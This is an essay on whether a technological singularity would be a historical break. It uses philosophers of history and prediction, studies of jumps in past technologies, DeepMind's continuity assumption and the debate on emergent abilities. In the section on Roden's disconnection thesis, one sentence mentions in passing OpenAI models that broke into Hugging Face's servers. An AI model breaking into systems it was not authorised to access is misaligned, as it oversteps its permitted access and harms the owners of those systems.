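LeCun's reply raises the question of what a machine would have to be better at to surpass people. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney object to the word "surpass" because it suggests that people and machines are advancing along a single scale. AI already far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that a child can do. If they are right, machines may overtake us at different tasks at different times rather than at a single moment.

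Bostrom doubted that anyone could recognise the singularity from the inside. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compares it to crossing the event horizon of a black hole, after which everything seems the same to the traveller as before. If the comparison holds, Altman could not have known from experience that we were "past the event horizon". He would need a theory of where the horizon is. In the same article, the scientist Gary Marcus complains that none of the chief executives making these claims has defined what they mean, and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, calls talk of the singularity "made up". In March, Huang had said that AI had in effect already reached the general abilities of a human.

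These announcements are weak evidence of a break between two states. Altman explicitly describes a continuous change, Hassabis's image of foothills suggests a gradual rise, and the people who have a definite threshold in mind disagree about which one it is.

### Describing the wheel before anyone has made one

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can forecast the whole course of history, with or without superhuman minds. His target was historicism, the belief that social science can discover laws of historical development and use them to foretell the future. He summarised the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957):

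1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper defended that step by arguing that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. Anyone who knew today what they would discover next year would already have discovered it. Because this reasoning covers machines, a superintelligence would also have a prediction horizon, set by its own future discoveries.

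A predictor can still forecast what somebody else will learn. A teacher knows that her pupils will be able to solve quadratic equations by the summer, because she already can. But humanity as a whole has no teacher who already knows what it will learn. Popper's argument rules out only a complete forecast of history. He accepted that many social predictions are possible, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen to rents if a city stops building houses.

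Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with a story about the wheel. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When his companion asks what a wheel is, he struggles to find words for a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just invented it by describing it. MacIntyre concludes that predicting a radically new concept is incoherent, since the prediction has to contain the concept.

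The story works only if the man describes the wheel in full. If he had said only that people would find a way to move heavy loads without dragging them, he would have told his companion something true and useful without inventing the wheel. The story is also about coming up with the idea of a wheel, not building one. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, in the 1830s but never completed it. Anyone who read his plans could have described a world with programmable machines about a century before it existed.

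Innovation limits what people can describe in advance, even when human understanding develops continuously. To describe a modern hospital's trouble with antibiotic resistance, someone in 1850 would have needed to know that bacteria cause disease, that certain drugs kill them, and that the survivors pass on their resistance. Scientists worked these ideas out one after another over the following century, though a doctor in 1850 could have learned them all in an afternoon if anyone had known enough to teach them.

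People may be unable to describe a later state for two reasons. Like the doctor, they may lack concepts that they could learn if somebody explained them, or they may be unable to learn the concepts at all. The first problem arises in every period with new ideas, so we would expect a writer in 2026 to be unable to describe the world of 2060 whether or not a singularity comes first.

The Riemann proof shows how much people can know about a discovery beforehand. Mathematicians had been able to state the hypothesis since 1859, and most believed it. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two existing areas, but he couldn't have said which without being well on the way to the proof. The date was also a surprise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky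 as saying that a week before the announcement forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

Mark Silcox applies Popper to the singularity in *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*. Popper used the example of a typhoon to distinguish two kinds of prediction. Saying that a typhoon is coming is a prophecy, which is useful because people can take shelter. Saying that a shelter needs buttresses on its north side to survive one is a technological prediction, which tells people how to get a result they want. Popper thought that social science could make technological predictions, and that historicists were wrong to prophesy the course of history.

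Silcox places speculation about the singularity between engineering prediction and forecasting from broad historical patterns, which Popper attacked. Supporters expect human ingenuity to produce the singularity, so forecasting it resembles an engineer's prediction. But they also regard it as a sign of the permanent limits of human reason, and many present it as the natural outcome of patterns in history. Good's argument includes both kinds of forecasting, since it combines a recipe for an intelligence explosion with a forecast of what follows.

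Silcox also considers fiction about life alongside superior machines, including Iain M. Banks's novels and a short story by Bruce Sterling. He argues that imagining such a life calls for more scepticism about people's ability to understand their own history than even Popper allowed. Popper's argument is about foresight, so historians can still explain a discovery once somebody has made it. If machines made the important discoveries and people couldn't follow them, historians might be unable to explain events even afterwards. This would be a real difference from the past, but it requires the machines' ideas to be impossible for people to learn, which Popper's argument doesn't show.

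### Whether a state could lie beyond all our concepts

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn is the usual source for the idea that people on two sides of a great change can fail to understand one another. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he called successive scientific theories incommensurable, a term from geometry for lengths that have no common unit, such as the side and diagonal of a square. Ptolemaic astronomers defined a planet as a body that wandered among the fixed stars, so they counted the Sun and the Moon as planets but not the Earth. Copernicus counted the Earth as a planet and excluded the Sun. Because the two sides used the same word for different groups of bodies, neither could state the other's view just by swapping one term for another.

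In a 1983 essay, Kuhn distinguished translating a language from learning it. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, and no modern term means quite the same thing. A historian can still learn to use the word as they did and teach it to students. On Kuhn's account, then, the concepts that follow a scientific revolution are hard to translate into earlier ones, but people can still learn them.

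Donald Davidson went further and denied that there could be a completely alien way of thinking. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he tied conceptual schemes to languages, so that two people have different schemes only if neither can translate what the other says. An alien scheme that worked would then be a language whose sentences were largely true but which we could not translate. Davidson thought this made no sense, because we do not understand truth in a language independently of translation. To say what makes the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" true, an English speaker has to say that it is true if and only if snow is white, which already translates it.

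Davidson treated partial failures of translation similarly, arguing that we can identify a disagreement with someone only if we already agree on a great deal. If a stranger seems to say that the kettle is a horse, we usually conclude that we have misunderstood a word. Davidson also remarked that Kuhn explained very well, in modern language, how things looked before a scientific revolution.

Kuhn, however, was looking back and had the concepts of both periods, while a person trying to describe the future has only the earlier ones. A translator can put a physics textbook into English today because English speakers have added words such as "electron" since 1850. Davidson's argument is therefore most convincing about languages that people could extend in this way, and it assumes that speakers could always master the additions.

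Thomas Nagel rejected that assumption in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people with a permanent mental age of nine, who could never understand Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, or Gödel's theorem about the limits of mathematical proof. Even if everyone were like that, the equations and the theorem would still be true. A philosopher among them who used Davidson's argument to deny that there might be truths beyond their reach would be wrong. Nagel saw no reason to think ordinary adults are any different. A person can also say "there are truths that I could never understand" without translating any of them, just as someone can say there are books in a locked room without knowing their titles.

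Nagel has the stronger argument about what is possible. But his example is persuasive because his readers already know about Maxwell's equations and can see what the nine-year-olds are missing. Nobody can give such an example for humanity as a whole, because explaining the missing truth would show that people can grasp it. The possibility of truths beyond human understanding does not show how many there are or whether they would matter to anyone's life.

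If visitors gave radios to the people in Nagel's imaginary world, even they would soon learn that a radio carries voices over long distances, needs a battery, and works badly in a tunnel. They could give a true and informative description of life with radios without being able to understand the theory. Similarly, people might be able to partly describe a state that contained truths beyond human concepts.

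People could reach it without crossing a gap. If the mental age of Nagel's people rose by one month per generation, it would go from nine to eighteen in 108 generations, and some of the last generation could study Maxwell's equations. Each generation could learn nearly everything its children knew, but the first could never have learned the equations.

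## What must persist for two states to belong to one history

The first and last generations of Nagel's slowly improving people would understand little of each other's science. A historian could still write a single history of them, because each generation descends from the one before. If the cleverer people lived on another planet and had no connection with the others, the historian could describe both peoples but could not say that one had changed into the other.

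### A change needs something that changes

The American philosopher Arthur Danto (2007), in *Narration and Knowledge*, a book that first appeared in 1965 under another title, gave historical explanation a simple form:

1. x is F at one time.
2. Something happens to x.
3. x is G at a later time.

The first and third lines state the change, and the second explains it. For example, a fence is white on Monday, a neighbour paints it on Tuesday, and it is green on Wednesday. If the green fence is a different fence, the painting explains nothing, because no fence went from white to green.

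Whether there was a change can depend on which thing the historian tracks. Suppose a shoe shop stood on a corner in 1990 and a phone shop stands there now. The premises have changed use, but the shoe business didn't turn into a phone business, because it closed and a different firm took over the lease.

A jump also needs an x, something that persists through the change. The payday balance jumps from £200 to £2,200, but it belongs to the same account throughout. If the holder had closed that account and opened another elsewhere with £2,200, neither account's balance would have jumped. A break that nothing survived would therefore be the end of one thing and the beginning of another, rather than a jump.

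Forecasts of a singularity often leave unclear what is supposed to persist through the change. If it is humanity, people are the most intelligent at first and then come second to machines. If it is the Earth, the most intelligent beings on it are first human and then something else. The choice matters most if everyone dies, because the Earth would still have a later state but humanity would not.

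Philosophers of history call x the "central subject" of a narrative. It may be a person, a society or a chain of islands, as long as it has a location in space and time. In *Historicity and explanation*, Ereshefsky and Turner (2019) use a story to show that a chain of causes is not enough to make a history. Ada runs for a train and catches it. Her shopping bag reminds another passenger, Benson, that he needs groceries, so he gets off and buys apples. Cecilia sees him and buys some too. Each event helps to cause the next, but nothing in the story persists or develops.

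One history can connect two states that look nothing alike, because its central subject can change beyond recognition. In one account that Ereshefsky and Turner use, insect wings descend from the gills of ancient aquatic crustaceans. The central subject is the lineage, since no individual gill turned into a wing. The lineage passed through insects that had gills as larvae and wings as adults.

Mendiola Mejía, in *La explicación histórica*, objects that Danto's account lets us know episodes but not change itself. The white fence and the green fence are like two photographs, and a photograph of the half-painted fence would only add a third. Two censuses leave the same kind of gap. *History as Narrative* (1969) partly answers this objection by arguing that stories fill in the gaps in experience and so make continuity visible. But it also holds that no rule can determine when a story is complete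 enough. If a story goes straight from "people ran the world" to "machines ran the world", the apparent jump may come only from what the story leaves out.

### The day the singularity began

Danto also imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens at the moment it happens and writes it all down at once. In 1618 the Chronicler would record that rebels in Prague threw the emperor's officials out of a window. But the Chronicler could not write "The Thirty Years War begins", because nobody could know yet that the war would last thirty years.

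Danto called this a narrative sentence, one that describes an event by referring to something later. *Essentially narrative explanations* (Roth, 2017) gives the example that the fortieth president of the United States starred in *Bedtime for Bonzo*. The film came out in 1951, but no one could describe its star that way until Ronald Reagan took office thirty years later. Roth concludes that the list of truths about a past time keeps growing after it is over.

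"The day the singularity began" also describes a day by what came after it. When Altman announced in July 2026 that the singularity had begun, he may have been like someone in Prague in 1618 announcing a thirty years' war, who could have guessed right but could not yet have known. Whether the comparison holds depends on what he meant by "singularity". People can look for evidence now if he meant only a period in which AI helps to speed up its own progress, but they have to wait if he meant a change after which human affairs no longer continue in their familiar form.

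Biologists have the same difficulty with new species. When a small population becomes cut off from the rest, it may die out, rejoin the others or become a separate species. The separation counts as the start of a new species only if the population later becomes one. *What did Danto show?* quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described biologists as "retrospectively crowning" such a separation.

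The same paper distinguishes two reasons why witnesses may lack the later description. The outcome may not be settled yet, as with the new species, or the facts may already be there but the witnesses lack the concept they need. In 1831, Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in the Welsh valley of Cwm Idwal. Neither man noticed the scored rocks and perched boulders that a glacier had left around them. Darwin later wrote that the valley's history was at least as plain to see as that of a burnt-down house.

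Both problems could affect someone looking for a singularity in 2026. The outcome is still unknown, and the most important development may be one that nobody yet knows how to classify. Historians might eventually date the singularity's beginning to a day that seemed ordinary at the time.

*What did Danto show?* argues that none of this is special to history and that it matters little in practice, since everyone already knows that some explanations have to wait. That seems right about research in general, but the need to wait does weaken some of the evidence people offer about the singularity. Neither an ordinary-looking year nor a widespread feeling that something has begun proves whether it has.

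Narrative sentences also connect the two states that a singularity is supposed to separate. Anyone who could truthfully say "the singularity began that day" would have to know about both the day and what followed, and would already be treating them as parts of one history.

### Arrivals with no past

The historical theorist Zoltán Boldizsár Simon (2018), in *History Begins in the Future*, thinks that a single x is the wrong model for how people now see the future. In his account, late Enlightenment philosophers invented the modern ideas of history, change and an open future together. They described how one subject, such as humanity, reason or freedom, developed through stages while remaining itself. The future would bring out what had been in it from the start. The Marquis de Condorcet, for instance, divided history into epochs. The last epoch, the future progress of mankind, was still to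 come, and it gave the earlier ones their significance.

Simon argues that these three ideas depend on one another, so nobody can change one and keep the others. If people come to expect a different kind of future, they need a different idea of history. He believes expectations have already changed. In films, laboratories and public debate, he finds expectations of what he calls unprecedented change, meaning the arrival of a subject with "no origin and no past condition from which it could unfold".

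Simon's best example is the technological singularity, which he assumes would create sentient machines. A historian using the older model would describe these machines as a later stage of something that already existed. Simon thinks this description fails for machines that outsmart people or even wipe them out, because people can't make sense of that prospect as the next stage of human development.

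A disruption has to disrupt something, but Simon has given up the long continuous development that it might have interrupted. He answers that each new subject disrupts the course of an earlier one, which itself arose through a disruption. History is then a series of subjects, each replacing the last. He calls this a "disrupted singular". It is singular because it still gathers all the separate histories into one process, and disrupted because no single subject runs through that process.

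Simon uses "unprecedented" to describe how people perceive a change, and he doesn't claim that the change itself is unprecedented. He also doesn't predict a singularity. His argument relies only on the fact that people look ahead and see something with no past.

He also admits that nobody can conceive of something utterly unfamiliar, because people can only make sense of a thing by connecting it with something they know. His solution is to make unprecedented change itself familiar. People can recognise the next arrival as unprecedented if they also see the past as a series of unprecedented arrivals.

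Under that solution, however, the singularity belongs to a known kind of event, so people already know something about it and it is no longer wholly without precedent. The past may also not contain the series of earlier arrivals that the solution needs. The obvious candidate is the rise of humankind, to which Vinge compared the singularity. But humans descend from other primates through a long line of intermediate populations, so their appearance looks like an arrival only from a great distance in time.

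A series also needs something that unites its members. One example is the Hawaiian Islands, which Ereshefsky and Turner use to explain central subjects. Kauai formed about five million years ago, Oahu about three million and the island of Hawaii about 400,000. None of them turned into the next, so each was a new island. They still share one history because the Pacific plate has been moving over the same hot spot in the Earth's mantle, and eruptions there built all of them.

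Simon could say that people unify the arrivals by thinking of them as one process, which would fit his emphasis on perception. But then those people persist from one arrival to the next, so they are the kind of subject he wanted to do without.

### Machines with a family history

The obvious objection to Simon is that AI systems do have a past. Developers train language models on text that people wrote, using chips that firms designed and made, and they build each version with what they learned from the last. A historian could trace the machines back at least to the computers of von Neumann's day, and some of the texts to ancient Greece. A long chain of causes like this is one of the things Gerschenkron meant by continuity.

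Simon replies that histories of this sort "domesticate the new". When people worry about intelligent machines, historians tell them about the automata of antiquity or the Middle Ages, as if there were little to worry about. He makes the same complaint about the Anthropocene, the proposed period in which humans became a geological force. Historians debate whether it began with steam engines 250 years ago or with hunters eleven thousand years ago, but telling delegates at a climate conference that it began eleven thousand years ago hardly helps them to act.

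Knowing something's ancestry can make people complacent about it, but it doesn't have to. When a new coronavirus appeared at the end of 2019, researchers soon recognised it as a relative of the virus that causes SARS. They didn't dismiss it as familiar, and earlier work on its relatives helped them design vaccines quickly.

Simon could also reply, though he doesn't put it this way, that a thing's materials can have a long history when the thing itself has none. If some members of a chess club and some members of a bridge club start a choir, the singers all have a past, but the choir has no earlier, less developed stage. Similarly, texts and chips may be old while the subject that developers make from them is new.

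This is a good distinction, but it makes almost everything unprecedented, including every new choir and every baby. To single out the singularity, Simon would have to say that a new *kind* of subject arrives. But kinds usually have borderline cases, and the first sentient machine, if there ever is one, may differ only slightly from the version before it. That machine would be the first of its kind only if sentience begins at a sharp threshold, and nobody knows whether it does.

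Simon's safest reply is his qualification that the claim is about how people see the future, which a family tree can't refute. But the claim then needs evidence about people's views, and those views differ. Vinge fits the description fairly well, whereas Altman and Kurzweil describe a smooth curve. Simon also makes an exception for human enhancement, whose supporters claim to continue the Enlightenment project of perfecting human beings. That exception covers much of Kurzweil's forecast and Vinge's biological route to the singularity.

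### Descendants that leave

In *The Disconnection Thesis*, the philosopher David Roden (2013) offers a way to describe a break in which the newcomers have ancestors. He asks how descendants of present-day humans could stop being human. One answer is that humans have an essence, such as rationality, which the descendants would lack. Roden prefers not to assume an essence and asks instead what the descendants belong to.

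He distinguishes the biological species from the "Wide Human", a network of people together with their languages, cities, tools and domestic animals. Something belongs to this network as long as it depends on the network to keep functioning and contributes to it. Mobile phones and toothbrushes both belong. People depend on the network too. For example, nobody is born able to multiply very large numbers, and those who can do it have learned written numerals and a method.

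"Wide descent" covers anything that comes out of the network by a technical process. Roden defines it in two steps:

1. Anything that a part of the Wide Human causes to exist through a technical process is a wide descendant.
2. So is anything that a wide descendant causes to exist in the same way.

The second step can be applied repeatedly, so a machine designed by another machine is still a wide descendant, however many generations of machines separate it from the last human engineer. The disconnection thesis defines a posthuman as a wide descendant that has ceased to belong to the Wide Human because of some technical alteration, or a wide descendant of such a being.

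A line of descent can continue after membership ends, because descent depends on where something came from, while membership depends on how it lives now. A kitten that grows up in the woods will always be descended from house cats, but it may not belong to a household. Roden uses the same comparison when he says posthumans would have gone "feral".

Suppose a line of self-copying machines at first needs people for a hundred jobs, such as mining copper and repairing power lines, and each new generation does ten more of those jobs itself. The tenth generation after the first needs nobody. Each generation differs from the one before by only ten jobs, yet by the end the line has left the human network it began in. Only the yes-or-no judgment of whether a machine belongs to that network changes all at once, and people could disagree about when to change it, for example over whether a machine that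 still needs help with ten jobs is a member or a partial exception.

Roden accepts that disconnection could be partial and slow compared with a human lifetime. He imagines descendants who share thoughts directly and stop thinking in sentences. They might gradually leave human society, though some might keep enough language to talk to the people they had left.

Disconnection is therefore different from the arrival of superintelligence. A machine far cleverer than any human would still belong to the Wide Human if it did useful work there and relied on people to run its power stations. A colony of self-repairing robots might leave the Wide Human without being especially clever, although Roden thinks that beings with less than human capacities are unlikely to do so. Even the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers depended on human-built computers and electricity.

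In a later essay, *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) restricts the thesis to agents, because otherwise every ruin and discarded phone would become posthuman when people stopped using it. But he concedes that the thesis provides no criteria for telling when a disconnection has occurred, partly because people might not recognise the new agents. He imagines a "hyperplastic" being that can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own structure. On certain assumptions about mind and body, such a being would have no use for ideas like belief and desire, and observers looking for beliefs and desires would find nothing they could interpret.

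After this concession, the thesis still describes what disconnection would be but provides no test for it. Observers could still check some of the signs in ordinary cases, such as whether a group of machines makes its own spare parts. Roden also thinks the first disconnection would be hard to foresee, because people could learn its important effects only by letting the process run. After seeing one, they might be able to predict others of the same type.

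Roden argues that if humans have no essence, no fixed boundary separates what they can understand from what they can't, so nothing, including posthumans, is beyond their understanding in principle. This is close to Davidson's rejection of alien conceptual schemes, though Roden argues for it differently. The argument is only partly reassuring, because a limit can last without being part of anyone's essence. Roden allows that posthuman thought might be incomprehensible to anyone who had not been similarly altered.

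### Which breaks the three accounts allow

A fleet of machines arriving from another star is a useful test case, because nobody on Earth would have helped make it.

| What happens | Danto's schema | Simon's disrupted singular | Roden's disconnection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thing changes very fast, or jumps | A change in that thing | Development, if the thing remains itself | A break only if something leaves the human network |
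| People build a new kind of mind, and it stays in their society | A change in the society or the planet | A break if people see the mind as having no past | No break |
| The new minds gradually stop depending on people | A change in the lineage of machines | A break if people see a new subject replacing an old one | A break, possibly by degrees |
| Machines arrive from another star | Something that happens to the Earth | A break if people see it that way | No break, because the machines don't descend from humans |

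Danto's schema is the most permissive about the speed and size of a change. It allows any change, including a jump, as long as the historian can name something that exists before and after it. Roden's thesis allows humans and their successors to separate, but every posthuman still has a chain of causes leading back to people. After the separation there would be two histories with a shared beginning, as there are after one species splits into two.

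Only Simon allows a subject with no past, as a feature of how people see the future. Even the machines from another star would have a past, which people could perhaps learn about later. The past of machines that people build is already on record.

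## How often technologies jump, and what AI progress shows

Danto's schema allows for a jump but doesn't show how likely one is. Earlier technologies offer some evidence. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers extended until 2020, looks for cases where a technology suddenly got far ahead of its past record.

### Years of progress at once

The researchers measured jumps in years. For a record such as the longest bridge span, they worked out how fast it had been improving and how long it would have taken to reach the next record at that rate. In their example, a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

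They called a jump of ten years or more moderate and one of a hundred years or more large. They also called some jumps "robust", meaning that the new figure clearly departed from an established trend. If the earlier figures are scattered or sparse, a new figure off their trend line is not very surprising.

The method picks out steps in a record that are very large compared with what came before. These are not jumps in the strict mathematical sense, which would include every new record, however small the improvement, because a record stays the same until somebody breaks it.

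Of the 38 trends the researchers examined, 15 had at least one large jump, and 12, or 32 per cent, had at least one that was also robust. Ten events produced all the large robust jumps. On average, these jumps made up 1.4 per cent of the new figures in a trend but 14 per cent of its total progress. A trend had about one such jump every thousand years.

AI Impacts treats the 32 per cent as a loose upper limit, not a rate for technology in general, because of how it chose the trends. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty and partly by searching the web for pictures of abrupt graphs. They then favoured trends that seemed likely to contain jumps and for which they could find data. However, they may have missed some jumps, because they followed some trends for only part of their history.

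The data are often poor, and many decisions relied on judgment. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, a summary of the findings, Grace (2020) expects many small errors but would be surprised if the list of ten events gained or lost more than three.

### A bomb and a ship

Nuclear weapons brought the largest jump that was due mainly to physics. An explosive's relative effectiveness is the amount of TNT needed to match the effect of one unit of it. The highest figure rose from around 0.5 to around 2 over about a thousand years, then reached about 4,500 in 1945. AI Impacts counts this as roughly 7,000 years of progress at once.

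The number of years by which the bomb was early depends as much on the assumed shape of the earlier trend as on the bomb itself. If the trend was exponential, going from 0.5 to 2 in a thousand years took two doublings, or one every five hundred years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven more, so the bomb was some 5,600 years early on these rounded figures. If the trend was a straight line, rising by 1.5 in a thousand years, the bomb was three million years early. It was far off the trend in both cases.

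Grace lists several features of nuclear weapons that may explain the jump. Nuclear fission releases far more energy per unit of mass than chemical reactions do, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material to keep going. The project to build the bomb also cost about $23 billion in 2018 prices. But the weapons were not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power, so a chart of explosive power per dollar might show no jump.

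When the steamship *Great Eastern* appeared in 1858, it weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel had designed it on a scale that nobody else had attempted, but it needed no new physics. AI Impacts had no full record of the world's largest ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's biggest warships. The ship was around 400 years ahead of the trend set by their earlier growth.

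However, the warships had been growing along something close to a hyperbola, the kind of curve that von Foerster and his colleagues fitted to world population. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of this curve. Even a much larger ship could hardly have been further ahead, because the curve reached infinity in the late 1860s. In fact, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. One man's ambition can therefore produce a very large jump in a measurement and leave the rest of the industry much as it was.

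### Thresholds and the choice of measure

Whether a technology counts as a jump depends even more on what is measured than on the shape of the trend. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, took 16 hours to carry a message of 98 words, while the fastest ships took about nine days to cross. For a message of 140 characters, AI Impacts counts a jump of more than 2,000 years. But for messages longer than about 1,400 words, a ship would have been faster.

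Some jumps happen because a technology improves smoothly but can't affect the record until it passes a threshold. Ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when two pilots flew across nonstop at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but until then none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed, so the 1919 flight added sixteen years of gains in speed to the record at once.

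Intercontinental missiles did the same in 1957. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it starts off at around 7,000 knots. The first successful one was therefore bound to be much faster than any aeroplane. It cut the time needed to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from around 14 hours to 24 minutes. A jump like this can still lie within people's prediction horizon. Grace points out that someone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted it, because rockets were improving faster than planes and the speed they needed was known.

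Trends in particular product features, such as ship size, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. In 1987, for example, physicists found a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at over 90 degrees above absolute zero, when the record had been about 30. That jump equaled 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and afterwards the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them the change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that somebody should check.

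Only two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so steadily from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the current period of AI, was only a few years ahead of the trend in earlier entries, though there were only two years of earlier results to compare it with. Two trends are too few to tell whether AI differs from other technologies in this respect.

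### Google DeepMind's assumption

Google DeepMind bases its safety plan partly on what it calls "approximate continuity" (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*). The company assumes that AI's general capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs.

They make no such assumption about calendar time. If AI systems did ten years' worth of AI research in a month, capabilities might jump on a chart of capability against time. On a chart of capability against research effort, the curve could still be smooth, because effort would have jumped too. In that case, the assumption would still hold.

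The researchers need this assumption because they want to test their safety methods on each generation of models and correct mistakes before the next one. They can tolerate some surprises, as long as they aren't too large, frequent or general. For instance, a model shouldn't go from failing at a task to doing it reliably in a single step, and a sudden improvement should be confined to a narrow skill.

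Their first argument is about large research efforts in general. Thousands of people working on AI divide it into many smaller problems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves progress limited by the others. If solutions can substitute for one another, total progress is the sum of many contributions, and a jump in one changes the sum little. They cite AI Impacts for evidence that large jumps are rare. That is a fair reading of the rate, one jump per trend every thousand years, but it is less obvious given that the jumps supplied 14 per cent of all progress. Grace also wrote that jumps had turned out to be more common than she expected.

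The second argument comes from broad tests of AI. In 2024, Owen found that he could predict a model's average score across many tasks to within 20 percentage points when extrapolating to ten times as much computing power. That leaves plenty of room for surprises, since a forecast of 50 per cent would cover anything from 30 to 70. In the same year, Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error rate on 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the computing power, which leaves much less room for surprises.

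Of the arguments against their view, Shah and colleagues take threshold effects most seriously. A model's reasoning may have to reach a certain level of coherence, after which many new abilities arrive at once. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which people ask a model to write out its working before it answers, is a precedent because it only begins to help once models are large enough.

They discount this for two reasons. First, the threshold is only the point at which chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its working, overtakes ordinary prompting. The average score with chain-of-thought prompting rises smoothly throughout. Second, thresholds are common in other technologies, but jumps are rare.

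The first reason is convincing for this example. When one smooth curve overtakes another, the best performance available changes slope where they cross but doesn't jump. The Atlantic record jumped because aeroplanes couldn't fly far enough to cross the ocean until they were already much faster than ships. Chain-of-thought prompting had no such barrier, since people could use it as soon as it helped at all. A long job in which a single mistake spoils everything would be more like the aeroplane case. An AI system might improve at every part of the job for years while remaining useless for the whole, then become useful over a fairly short period.

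The second reason is weaker. At least three of the ten events on AI Impacts' list, the transatlantic flight, the missile and the bomb, involved a threshold. Thresholds seldom cause jumps, but when a large jump happens, a threshold is often part of the explanation. The low average rate of jumps should therefore be much less reassuring to someone who has found an important threshold in AI than to someone who has no reason to expect one.

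### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, language models seemed to provide examples of such thresholds. Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent" for abilities that small models lacked and large ones had, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. Scores on such tasks stay near chance as models grow, then rise steeply.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that most of these cases came from how researchers scored the answers. The most common measures were multiple-choice accuracy and exact match, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer. Suppose an answer has ten parts and a model gets each part right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a completely correct answer is then p¹⁰.

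| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Someone who marks only complete answers would see almost no change while the model's accuracy on each part rises from 50 to 80 per cent, then a sudden new ability as it rises from 80 to 99. Marking each part would show steady improvement throughout. When Schaeffer and colleagues used graded measures, such as how many characters a marker would have to change to correct the answer, measured progress was smoother and easier to predict.

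Having few models to compare can also make a smooth rise look abrupt. If five models cover a range in which computing power grows many thousandfold, there may be no model in the stretch where the score climbs. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues found that they could accurately predict Wei's examples by combining the results of many families of models.

Shah and colleagues reviewed the dispute in 2025 and found very few tasks on which models had gone from guessing to more than 90 per cent correct in one step. One was a set of arithmetic problems written in words, which GPT-3 learned to solve. Another was Hindsight Neglect, which researchers had chosen because larger models tended to do worse on it, a pattern that GPT-4 broke. In both cases, computing power had also risen sharply, by about tenfold or more between one model and the next.

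But they don't think graded marking settles the matter, even though it would suit their own assumption. People often care about the all-or-nothing result. A program that is 95 per cent correct may not run, and a graded score is no use to the customer. Researchers who find the right graded measure after seeing the sudden rise may also have an unfair advantage, because a forecaster has to choose one beforehand. Tasks such as writing code may have no obvious measure to choose.

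Their review narrows the disagreement that began in 2022. The sharp rises are mostly compatible with smooth underlying improvement, but useful results can still rise sharply. Forecasters can reduce the surprise by giving a model many more attempts. A success rate of 0.1 per cent would probably go unnoticed in a hundred attempts but produce about ten successes in ten thousand.

### A change of pace in 2024

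Single tests are a poor guide to long-run progress in AI because models soon score close to full marks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, finds that this usually takes one to three years. Its Capabilities Index combines many tests of different difficulty into one scale. GPT-4 scored about 126 when it came out in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025.

Progress on the index sped up in 2024. In data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by 6 points a year among ordinary language models and by 14 points a year among reasoning models, which produce a long stretch of working before they answer. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, but warned that its estimates for the period before 2023 were very uncertain.

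Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, fitted three of its four measures best. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast and also started higher. The faster rise alone would be a kink, but the higher start means there may also have been a small jump.

The jump is small in Epoch's later data. In mid-September 2024, the line for reasoning models was about 4.7 points above the other line, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. The two lines, extended backwards, cross in February 2024. A single bent line through the same scores would therefore bend some months before September, which probably explains the April date in the earlier analysis. A kink in the spring and a small step in the autumn thus describe nearly the same data.

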